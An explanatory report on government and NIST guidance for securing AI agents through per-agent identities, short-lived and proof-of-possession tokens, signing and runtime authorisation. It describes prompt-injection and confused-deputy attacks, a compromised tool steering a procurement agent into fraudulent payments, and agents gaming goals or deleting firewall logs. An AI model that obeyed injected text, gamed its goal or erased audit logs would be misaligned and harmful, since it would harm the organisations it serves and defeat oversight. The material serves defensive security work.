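# Government guidance on securing the actions of AI agents: credentials, signing and authorisation

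## AI agents that act, and the guidance governments have issued

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier for someone to review, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's email and accounts can read the supplier's invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. AI agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and governments have begun to issue guidance on securing them.

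The central document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that six cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published on 1 May 2026. Most of its controls (keys, certificates, access rules, logs) are older than AI agents. They are hard to apply to agents because nobody specifies each action in advance.

### How an agent works

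The agencies describe an agentic AI system as a large language model (LLM, the type of model behind chatbots) together with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Tools are programs the model can use, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. Memory keeps information from earlier steps. Planning breaks a goal into smaller tasks, and the goal can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server". The designer sets triggers, the conditions under which the agent starts work. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a job.

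For example, an incoming email might trigger an agent that handles invoices. The software around the model puts the email, the organisation's standing instructions and a description of each available tool into the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then produces a request to use a tool, say to look up the purchase order. The software runs that tool under whatever permissions the organisation gave the agent and adds the result to the context. The model produces its next request, and so on until the agent has paid the invoice or stopped.

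The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into a payment. Other software can therefore check the model's request, and refuse it, before the payment is made. Most controls on credentials and permissions work at this stage, so they do not depend on the model behaving well.

A person usually checks a text generator's output before it has any consequence. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) wrote when it released the guidance that traditional generative AI "typically requires human validation", while agentic systems operate autonomously. Without a person checking, a wrong output can become a wrong payment. A chatbot's security depends largely on what it might disclose and what falsehoods a reader might believe. An agent's security also depends on what it has permission to do, and in the agencies' view those permissions directly determine how much risk it can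 introduce.

Agents are hard to secure for other reasons too. An agent reads material from outsiders, such as that supplier's email, in the same context as the organisation's own instructions. The agencies also warn that an agent may act differently on two identical prompts, because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings, so a test it passed last week is weak evidence of how it will behave today. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them.

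### Some terms from computer security

Authentication is checking who or what is making a request, and authorisation is deciding whether that party may do what it asks. For example, a payment system authenticates an order by checking that it comes from the company's procurement agent and not from a stranger's program. It then checks authorisation, and blocks the agent from paying a supplier who is not on the approved list. A principal is any party that a system recognises as a distinct actor with its own identity and rights, whether a person, a program or an agent.

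A credential is the key, certificate or token that a principal presents when it makes a request. For example, the procurement agent sends a token with each order to the payment system. Anyone who steals a credential may be able to impersonate its owner.

Many credentials use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The procurement agent can use its private key to put a digital signature on a payment order. The bank needs only the public key to check that the agent's key made the signature and that nobody has altered the amount since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular principal.

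These mechanisms help establish who sent a request but cannot show why. Attackers have two well-known ways to exploit this limitation.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an agent's input and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The agencies' example is a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Nobody has a full remedy, and CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that some companies admit the problem may never be solved. The agencies say only that strong controls on input can "partially mitigate" many common risks of LLM applications.

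A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using those privileges for them. For instance, a calendar bot might have access to everybody's meetings. An employee who cannot open the directors' calendars asks the bot what the directors are discussing on Thursday, and it answers.

In both cases the request comes from the genuine agent, with genuine credentials. Flawless authentication would let it through.

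### The joint guidance: authors, audience and status

The six authors are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives the publication date as 1 May, but the NSA's release is dated 30 April. In July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), with small changes of wording. For example, it advises organisations to adopt agentic AI "cautiously" instead of "with security in mind".

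The agencies wrote the guidance for people who design, develop, deploy and operate agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The advice is voluntary. The agencies "recommend" the measures, and the NSA "encouraged" organisations to adopt them. A disclaimer at the end states that the material is general and not legal advice, and declines liability for any loss from relying on it.

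The agencies want organisations to secure AI agents using the frameworks they already have. CyberScoop fairly took the central message to be that agentic AI does not need a new security discipline. The agencies point to principles such as zero trust (checking every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network), defence in depth (overlapping controls, so that no single failure leaves a system exposed) and least privilege (giving each user or program only the rights its task needs). They also concede that existing frameworks do not fit agents perfectly, because security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and rules made for human staff do not always suit autonomous software.

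### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more rights than its job requires, like an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies also count stolen identities as a privilege risk. Agents authenticate to services and to each other with secret keys or tokens, and thieves steal these when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

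To illustrate design and configuration risks, the agencies imagine a customer support agent to which an organisation has added another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions made when it started, the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

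Behaviour risks include specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart. The agencies also list deceptive behaviour, abilities that designers did not foresee, and deliberate manipulation by outsiders. In another of their examples, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

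Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' scenario, a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to each other, which strains the system. Some agents begin to produce false output, which others accept as true. Eventually one agent picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the group.

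Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out afterwards what happened. If several agents each make part of the decision to approve a payment, and each leaves only a partial log, an investigator may be unable to tell which agent caused an error.

The headings overlap. The patching agent appears under behaviour, but it only followed an instruction. Authorisation failed, because nobody checked whether the person giving the instruction was allowed to order the deletion of logs. This is an example of the confused deputy problem. In the customer support case, the damage also resulted from permissions that were too broad or out of date. Controls on identity and authorisation therefore address risks well beyond the privilege heading, although they do little about an agent that misinterprets its goal while acting within its permissions.

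### Where the advice sits in the document

The recommendations follow the stages of a system's life. The design chapter is for developers, the development chapter for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation chapters for vendors and operators. An appendix adds basic security measures that an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents.

This arrangement works better for planning a project than for finding all the advice on one control. The advice to give each agent its own keys is in the design chapter, while the advice to replace long-lived secrets is in the appendix. Rules on how agents may pass authority to one another are under the management of third-party components, where most people wouldn't look for them. The central check on each action appears under deployment and again under operation. An operator who read only the two chapters for operators would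 miss much of the advice on credentials.

### Low-risk tasks only

Before setting out detailed controls, the agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend considering alternatives to agents. For example, they suggest reducing or dropping repetitive, low-value tasks, which may carry less risk than automating them.

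This restriction to low-risk work is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. On the same page the agencies observe that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Later they explain how to issue credentials for high-impact actions and obtain approval for high-stakes ones, which would be unnecessary if agents kept to low-risk work. In the conclusion, they advise organisations to deploy agents in increments, *beginning* with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This suggests that the restriction is a starting point, and that the controls are for organisations that go further or already have. But the introduction doesn't present the restriction as a starting point, so a company whose agent pays invoices is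 going beyond the advice given there.

### The procurement agent

A hypothetical scenario in the joint guidance combines most of these problems.

An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor correspondence autonomously. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract store. It reviews those permissions only when the agent goes live. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does.

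An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation regarded as low-risk, and gains access to everything the agent can do. The attacker sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which no ordinary user could do. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action happens under the identity of a trusted agent, so the organisation is slow to notice.

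The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls for turning the compromise of one minor tool into a large loss. If the agent had only been able to read invoices, the same break-in would have exposed only invoices.

The agencies do not explain how control of the tool becomes control of the agent. There are at least two routes. The tool might have had access to the agent's credentials, which the attacker could copy and use to pose as the agent from anywhere. Or the tool might have returned instructions that the model then followed. The agencies mention elsewhere that tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the model. The account of crafted requests and a confused deputy fits the second route better, but real attackers could use either, and a defence against one may do little to stop the other.

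### The controls the agencies call for

Gathered from the different chapters, the main recommendations on credentials, signing and authorisation, with those on human oversight, come to six groups.

1. Developers should build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a trusted registry of its agents and deny access to any agent or key that is not in it.
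2. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, in place of secrets that stay valid for months or years. For high-impact actions the agencies want "just-in-time" credentials, which a system issues only at the moment of need, and before every privileged call the agent should supply a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. Authorised commands should carry a digital signature, and task definitions and constraints need integrity checks that reveal tampering. Agents should also provide attestation, which is signed evidence that they are running the expected, unmodified code.
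4. A central policy decision point, the component that answers allow or deny, should verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent is running. An approval from the day of deployment is not enough.
5. Agents must not change their own privileges. Where one passes authority to another, which is called delegation, the grant should have an expiry time and leave a record of who gave what to whom.
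6. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents should keep full logs but have no power to alter them, and in uncertain situations they should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer.

Separate identities, expiring credentials and fresh proofs make it hard for a thief to pose as the procurement agent. They do much less when the attacker gets the real agent to ask for the payment. The organisation then depends on narrow permissions, the check at the policy decision point, and the person who must approve the transfer. That person needs to see enough to realise that something is wrong.

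### NIST's technical work, and the change from "AI" to "SI"

The agencies keep to general terms on most of this. For instance, they want credentials to expire when a job is complete, but don't explain how a system should recognise completion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, is working on the detail through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The work began with a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and continued with a blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is still at an early stage, and the centre invites comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

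The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that directs federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's stated reason is that the new name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and does not change statutes or earlier documents.

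The label "SI agent" can mislead, because the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and an SI agent in a federal document need not have such an intellect. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines SI agents as systems that can interact with an environment and autonomously execute actions towards a goal, which is what AI agents do. Such a system is typically a generative model plus software that equips it with tools. The NSA and CISA had co-written the joint guidance under the old name five months earlier, and federal websites still mix the two terms.

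## Giving each agent its own identity

Suppose a company's five agents share one key. The payment system receives the same credential from all five, so its logs can't show which agent placed an order. If a thief copies the key, the company has to interrupt all five agents to replace it. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies therefore asks developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, which it describes as "a cryptographically anchored identity with its own unique keys or certificates".

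An agent proves its identity by signing requests with its own private key, which an impostor can't do even if it labels its requests "procurement agent". Once each agent has a key, the company can let one agent read invoices and another place orders, and it can shut off either without affecting the other. It can also suspend an agent without locking out the people who use it, an advantage listed in *Designing IAM for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026), a presentation on identity and access management (IAM) from the identity vendor WSO2.

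### From creation to removal

The agencies name three ways to create an agent's identity and don't rank them. A managed identity service, usually from a cloud provider, creates and replaces an agent's keys for the organisation. In a public key infrastructure, an authority trusted by the organisation signs a certificate for each agent. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder controls, with a public key that others can look up without relying on a central issuer.

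The organisation then enters the agent in a trusted registry, which links the agent's name to its key. The agencies do not say what else an entry should contain, but it should presumably at least name a person responsible for the agent. Bradshaw (2026) argues in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* that an agent needs a named sponsor, a bounded mandate and an explicit level of autonomy as well as a credential.

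Next, the organisation assigns the identity to a role. The "invoice reader" role, for instance, might let an agent open invoices and do nothing else. An administrator can then change what all invoice readers may do by editing the role.

When a request arrives, the receiving service looks up the agent and its key in the registry and refuses the request unless it finds both. This defeats squatting, the agencies' term for publishing a malicious agent under a legitimate or similar name, because the impostor has no registered key. An attacker who steals a registered key still passes the check, however. The agencies warn that detection tools may not help in that case, because they look for abnormal behaviour and the attacker appears to be a normal agent.

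The organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. An employee may have started an unregistered agent without telling anybody, and an entry with no running agent may be left over from a finished project, with a key that still works but that nobody monitors. The agencies do not suggest how often to compare. A weekly check would miss a sub-agent that exists for five minutes, so an organisation that allows sub-agents needs software that registers each one when it is created. Otherwise the sub-agents have to act under their parent's identity, and the logs will not have the distinction between parent and sub-agent that the agencies wanted.

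The agencies give the least attention to removing an agent. They don't describe it as a step, although it follows from the rule on refusal, since services should refuse an agent whose entry has been deleted. But a procurement agent may also have accounts in the email system, the contract store and the finance system, and somebody has to close them all.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE: a certificate without a stored password

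A program must prove its identity before it can receive a credential, which would seem to require another credential. Developers often avoid this problem by storing a key where the program can read it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo complain that these keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs that many people can open.

One solution is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, which are running programs. SPIRE is software that implements it. For the procurement agent, SPIFFE would work roughly as follows.

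1. An administrator registers the agent with a SPIRE server. The entry gives the agent a name and describes how to recognise it: the machines it runs on, its operating-system account, and the container image (the packaged copy of the program) it starts from.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it can present an identity document signed by the cloud provider. SPIRE's own name for this helper is an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.
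3. The procurement agent starts up and asks the helper for its identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which program is at the other end, and checks that program's account and image.
4. If these match the entry, the helper gives the procurement agent a private key and a certificate that the server has signed. It also hands over the certificates of the authorities the agent should trust.
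5. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires, typically within hours.

Nobody has to write a password into the agent's files. The organisation still has to trust the cloud provider, the operating system and above all the SPIRE server, because an attacker who controls the server can issue a certificate in any agent's name.

SPIRE recognises a program by its surroundings, which do not change when an AI agent's model reads a malicious email, so a hijacked agent keeps its certificate. Two agents that run the same software under the same account will also receive the same identity unless the administrator separates them, even if one has instructions to pay suppliers and the other to answer their questions. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker came in through a minor tool. If that tool runs inside the agent's container under the agent's account, it can get the agent's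 certificate from the helper. Running the tool as a separate program with its own registration would prevent this.

### How mutual TLS uses the certificate

TLS is the encryption behind secure websites. Normally only the website has a certificate, so the browser can verify the site but the site cannot verify the browser. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates.

When the procurement agent connects to the payment system, they first exchange fresh random values and temporary public keys, which both use to calculate the same encryption key. The payment system then sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far. The agent checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate names the payment system, and that the signature matches. The agent then sends its own certificate and signature, and the payment system makes the same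 checks. The payment system can now look up the agent in the registry and decide whether to accept an order.

The private keys never cross the network. Each signature covers values chosen for a single connection, so an eavesdropper who records the signature can't use it to open another connection.

The agencies want mutual TLS on every call between agents and from agents to services. This addresses one of the dangers they describe, in which attackers alter, replay or forge messages between parts of a system. They also write that mutual TLS ensures non-repudiation, but that is more doubtful, because the agent signs only the handshake that opens the connection, not each order it sends.

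Many companies place a gateway in front of their services, which can undo some of the benefit of giving each agent its own identity. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second connection to the payment system using the gateway's own certificate. Unless the gateway reliably passes on the agent's identity, the payment system can identify only the gateway.

### NIST's concept paper

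The joint guidance calls for these mechanisms without choosing among products or standards. NIST took up that question in its concept paper of February 2026, in which Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They named five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people
- authorising them
- delegating access, by linking an agent to the user it acts for
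- logging, by linking each action to the agent that took it
- tracking data flows, so that a decision about an action can take account of where the prompts and data behind it came from

The last of these goes beyond ordinary identity management. An organisation could use it to treat a payment request differently if the agent had just read an email from a stranger.

The standards under consideration do quite different jobs, and none covers the whole problem.

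| Standard | What it does | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects models to tools and data in a consistent way | Gives agents a common route to tools, relying on OAuth and OpenID Connect for security |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues and delivers tokens that carry access rights | Grants an agent limited access to a service |
| OpenID Connect | Adds identity information to OAuth | Tells a service which user or agent is involved |
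| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Issues cryptographic identities to running programs | Identifies and authenticates the agent itself |
| SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Closes a retired agent's accounts everywhere |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and objects | Sets fine-grained rules that can change with events |

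Booth and colleagues also plan to apply NIST's existing guidelines on zero trust, digital identity and token protection. NIST (2026) finalised the token protection guidelines in September.

Much of the paper consists of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an organisation should issue, update and revoke the agent's keys, and whether the agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, or to the boundaries of an organisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that more than 600 formal responses came in, and the NCCoE has put a summary of them on an online hub. Booth and three co-authors published their design tenets for agent identity systems on 27 October. The NCCoE's planned end product is a practice guide, with an example system that it will build in its laboratories from commercial technology.

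### One identity for life, or one for each task

The paper also asks whether the information that makes up an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* says that an agent may execute for minutes and act on behalf of several principals within a single task. A new identity for each task would keep the agent's work for one person separate from its work for another, and an attacker who stole the identity could do little with it once the task ended.

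An investigator needs an agent to keep the same identity over time to check, for example, whether a procurement agent has been overpaying one supplier since March. The agencies also recommend that organisations score each agent's trustworthiness and lower the score when it behaves oddly. An organisation cannot track that score over time if the agent gets a new identity every ten minutes.

An agent can keep one registered identity for as long as it is in service and receive a new credential, marked with the task, for each job. This is the most natural reading of the joint guidance, which calls for both a lasting registry and credentials that expire with the job.

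The agencies' guidance does not say when a changed agent still counts as the same agent. If the company replaces the underlying model or rewrites the standing instructions, the procurement agent may behave quite differently while keeping its name and good record. An organisation could at least record the model and the version of the instructions in the registry, and review the agent's role whenever either changes.

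### Borrowed passwords and local accounts

Many agents have no identity of their own. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work passwords because this is a quick way to get the agents into the systems they need.

If Alice lends her password to an agent, every service treats the agent as Alice. It gets all of her access, including access the task doesn't need, and she has to change her password to cut it off. The logs also record its actions as hers, so if it sends money to the wrong supplier, she can't easily show that she didn't do it herself. She can also blame the agent for a payment she made. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health information, where the parties need to be able to prove who did what.

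An agent can also acquire a password in the middle of a job. MCP has a feature called elicitation for asking the user for more information. This helps when a task is ambiguous, but it could also be used to ask for a password, and an agent that receives one can impersonate its user from then on. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

Local accounts cause a similar problem, even though nobody types in a password. A developer who starts a coding agent on her laptop usually runs it under her own login, so it can open any file and run any command that she can. The company's registry may have no record of it. NIST accepts that such agents will persist, since many developers prefer to work locally, and recommends a hardened harness (the software around the model) or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, that lets the agent run code without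 reaching the rest of the machine. A sandbox limits the damage, but the agent still needs separate credentials to identify itself to outside services.

Another shortcut is reusing a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Bradshaw describes a hypothetical incident in which a team in a hurry connects a procurement assistant through an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the assistant's authority, contracts awarded without competition, and changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. The company has only a mixture of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs to work out what happened.

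NIST's remedy is to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and rights, and each tied to the user or system that operates it. A reader from Atsign, a company that sells such a system, replied under the post that people fall into these habits because they are "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance alone won't stop them. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one.

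Separate identities also don't help much if old credentials still work. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited rights may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The logs would then show its actions under somebody else's name, so an organisation needs to find and cancel these credentials before it can rely on the names in them.

### Agents from outside

Inside a company, an administrator can require every agent to have a certificate before it runs, but an airline can't impose that on its customers. If a traveller gives an assistant her password and tells it to change a flight, the airline receives an ordinary login and may be unable to tell whether it comes from a person or an agent. If it can't tell, it can't give the agent narrower rights than the traveller has. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, is looking at ways to issue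 agents with authenticators tied to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

Booth and colleagues' project concentrates on agents within enterprises, where an organisation has more control and can see more. It will not at first address outside agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to begin, but it means that the most detailed government work on agent identity does not yet cover an unknown customer's agent visiting a company's website. The joint guidance's rule of refusing every unregistered agent does not help a business that wants such customers.

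Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official who wants digital IDs for AI agents, said in August that the federal government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not an agreed standard, proposes that competing registrars enrol agents, so that no single organisation controls who gets an identity. Agents whose identity is anchored in a hardware security component would receive the highest level of trust, and software-only agents would receive a lower one. *The new frontier of authorization, authentication, and security* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, lists agent-centric identities among the long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

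### A known agent can still do the wrong thing

If Bradshaw's team had given the procurement assistant its own certificate, registry entry and role, as the agencies ask, the investigation would have been shorter, and the company could have shut off the assistant without disturbing anything else that used the service account. But if the new role had carried the same permissions as the old account, the assistant would still have placed the same orders and changed the same bank details.

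In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker worked through a trusted agent, so stronger proof of the agent's identity would have made the fraudulent payments look more legitimate.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same objection to the identity systems being built for agents on the web. They will identify the agent requesting access to a site but not determine whether the site should grant it. Several readers of NIST's post agreed. One, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, argued that even after a system has identified an agent and granted it access, the system still has to establish the agent's authority for each consequential action, and should not carry out the action if it can't. Another pointed out that an agent may change tools mid-job while its key stays the same, so an identity check at the start will miss what the agent reads three steps later.

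## Short-lived credentials and proof of possession

A certificate proves who an agent is, but many of the services an agent uses require an API key instead. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs call, and an API key is a long string of characters that the agent sends with each request. A developer typically copies the key from the service's website once, and it then works for months, or until somebody cancels it.

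NIST acknowledges that giving an agent such a key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. But the key works for anyone who sends it, and it usually gives access to the whole service because the company cannot limit it to, say, reading invoices. A long-lived bearer token is slightly better because it can limit what its holder may do, but it too works for anyone who has a copy.

Copies of credentials leak easily. NIST lists configuration files, logs and markdown files (plain text files that developers use for notes and for agents' instructions) as places where keys are left unprotected. The identity vendor WorkOS, in *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), says credentials can also leak through malicious browser extensions and through proxies that decrypt traffic, as many gateways do. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agentic system gathers the keys for all its tools in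 one place, which makes it an attractive target.

An agent can also leak a key. If the key is in the model's context, an attacker can send an email that instructs the model to include it in a reply. Developers can prevent this by having the software around the model attach the key after the model produces its request, so the model never sees it.

### What the agencies ask for

The joint guidance recommends credentials that cover only the resources and operations a task needs and that expire when the task ends. If an agent gets extra rights for part of a task, the organisation should revoke them as soon as that part is finished.

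With just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, the procurement agent would hold only a token for reading invoices most of the time. To pay one, it would request a second token for that payment, valid for perhaps a minute. A thief who copied the agent's tokens at a random moment would usually get only the one for reading.

Making a credential expire exactly when the job ends is hard because the issuer normally sets the expiry time when it creates the token, before anyone knows how long the job will take. If an agent finishes in two minutes and its token lasts fifteen, someone who steals the token can use it for another thirteen minutes. Artis (2026), in *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, calls this gap "the attack surface" and proposes tying each credential to a task. This requires the software that runs the agent to notify the issuer when the task is over, so that the issuer can cancel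 the token. The expiry time then serves as a fallback in case the message never arrives.

### How an agent gets a token

Suppose the procurement agent needs to read invoices in the payment system, and the company uses tokens that expire after fifteen minutes. With OAuth, the standard for issuing tokens that carry access rights, the process could go as follows.

1. The agent connects to the token issuer and authenticates with its certificate.
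2. It requests a token for one service (the payment system) and one scope, which is a label for a set of permitted actions (here, reading invoices).
3. The issuer checks that the agent's role allows this. It then creates the token, a short record that it signs with its own private key.
4. The agent sends the token with each request to the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the signature with the issuer's public key. It also checks that the token is meant for the payment system, covers the requested action and has not expired. It doesn't need to contact the issuer.
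6. After fifteen minutes, the payment system refuses the token. If the agent is still working, it goes back to the issuer for another.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), NIST's draft token guidelines, lists what a token must contain. The list includes the issuer, the user or program the token is for, the time of issue, the period of validity, a unique identifier and the signature. It also includes the audience, which is the service that should accept the token. Without an audience field, a malicious calendar service could take the token an agent had sent it and try to use it on the payment system.

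Some issuers also provide a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens. This saves a human user from signing in every hour, but the refresh token is itself a long-lived secret that someone can steal. For programs, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend combining refresh tokens with compromise detection and device registration, and where possible with revocation and proof of possession. An agent that can authenticate with its own certificate may not need a refresh token.

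### How much a shorter lifetime helps

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment, it has half its lifetime left on average. The table shows how many requests the thief could make in that time at ten per second, an easy rate for software.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 38,880,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 |
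| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 300 |

Replacing a 90-day key with a fifteen-minute token reduces the average exposure by a factor of 8,640, to 7.5 minutes. A thief who makes 4,500 calls in that time can still copy a great many invoices, and a single call may be enough to change a supplier's bank details. A rate limit of one call a second would reduce the copying by limiting the thief to 450 calls.

Short lifetimes help most when a thief finds tokens in old logs, backups or configuration files, because those tokens have almost always expired. If a fifteen-minute token found in a log was issued at a random time in the past 30 days, the chance that it still works is 1 in 2,880. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools, because that attacker may see each token as soon as the agent uses it and can collect the next one when the first expires.

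### How DPoP ties a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard that extends OAuth so that a copied token does not work by itself. Whoever presents the token must also show that they hold a particular private key, so it is no longer a bearer token.

1. The agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. When it requests a token, it sends the public key with a short signed message, called a proof.
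2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token before signing it.
3. For every request to the payment system, the agent signs a new proof. This contains the address it is calling, the type of request, the time, a random identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The payment system checks the token as before. It then checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, that the proof fits this request, and that the agent made it recently.

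A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign a proof. If the log also contains an old proof, the payment system will reject it as expired. A thief who reuses a proof before it expires can only send the same type of request to the same address, and the payment system can block that too by recording the identifiers it has already seen. The payment system can also require the agent to include a random value that the system has just supplied, so that nobody can prepare proofs in advance.

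An issuer can instead tie a token to the certificate that the agent uses for mutual TLS. This is simple when the agent connects directly to the service, but when it connects through a gateway, the service doesn't receive the agent's certificate. DPoP works at the application level, so a gateway can pass the proof along with the request.

DPoP could supply the fresh proofs that the joint guidance calls for before every privileged call. NIST's blog post recommends DPoP against many kinds of token theft, and *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends tying tokens to their senders through either DPoP or mutual TLS.

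An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine may be able to copy the private key along with the token, so WorkOS's headline claim that such tokens make theft "a non-event" is too strong. If the company keeps the key in a hardware chip that never releases it, the attacker can't copy it but may still get the chip to sign proofs, though only while they control the machine. DPoP also leaves the body of the request unsigned, so a compromised gateway could change the amount of a payment without invalidating the proof.

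### NIST IR 8587

NIST and CISA published the final version of IR 8587, their token guidelines, on 15 September 2026. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that access and identity tokens should be valid for no more than an hour. Services must reject tokens that have expired or lack an audience field. Nobody may write tokens to logs, which would prevent one of the most common types of leak.

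An hour is four times the lifetime in the example above, but some common settings allow tokens to last longer still. Microsoft's identity platform gives each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by default, according to Identity Authority's *Token Lifetime*, so a customer who never changes the setting would miss the target.

In the draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid conceded that it is hard to set a single lifetime, since the right one depends on the system's other protections. They wanted shorter lifetimes for riskier resources and asked cloud providers to let customers choose them. They also suggested single-use tokens for high-risk applications. For an agent that pays invoices, these suggestions matter more than the one-hour maximum.

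A large part of IR 8587 concerns the issuer's signing key. Anyone who steals that key can forge a token for any agent, with any expiry date, so short lifetimes offer no protection. Foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Mascellino reports that organisations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and within a year elsewhere. At moderate impact and above, they must keep the keys in hardware-backed or isolated storage. These limits are looser than the draft's for keys that a cloud provider uses for several customers. The draft based the replacement period on who shared the key, and recommended 30 days for those keys.

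*Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) explains that IR 8587 is mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers and responds to a task that Executive Order 14306 gave NIST. Following it is voluntary, although the draft noted that government policy or a contract could make it binding. Galluzzo said that anyone in government or industry who uses tokens to manage access can draw on it.

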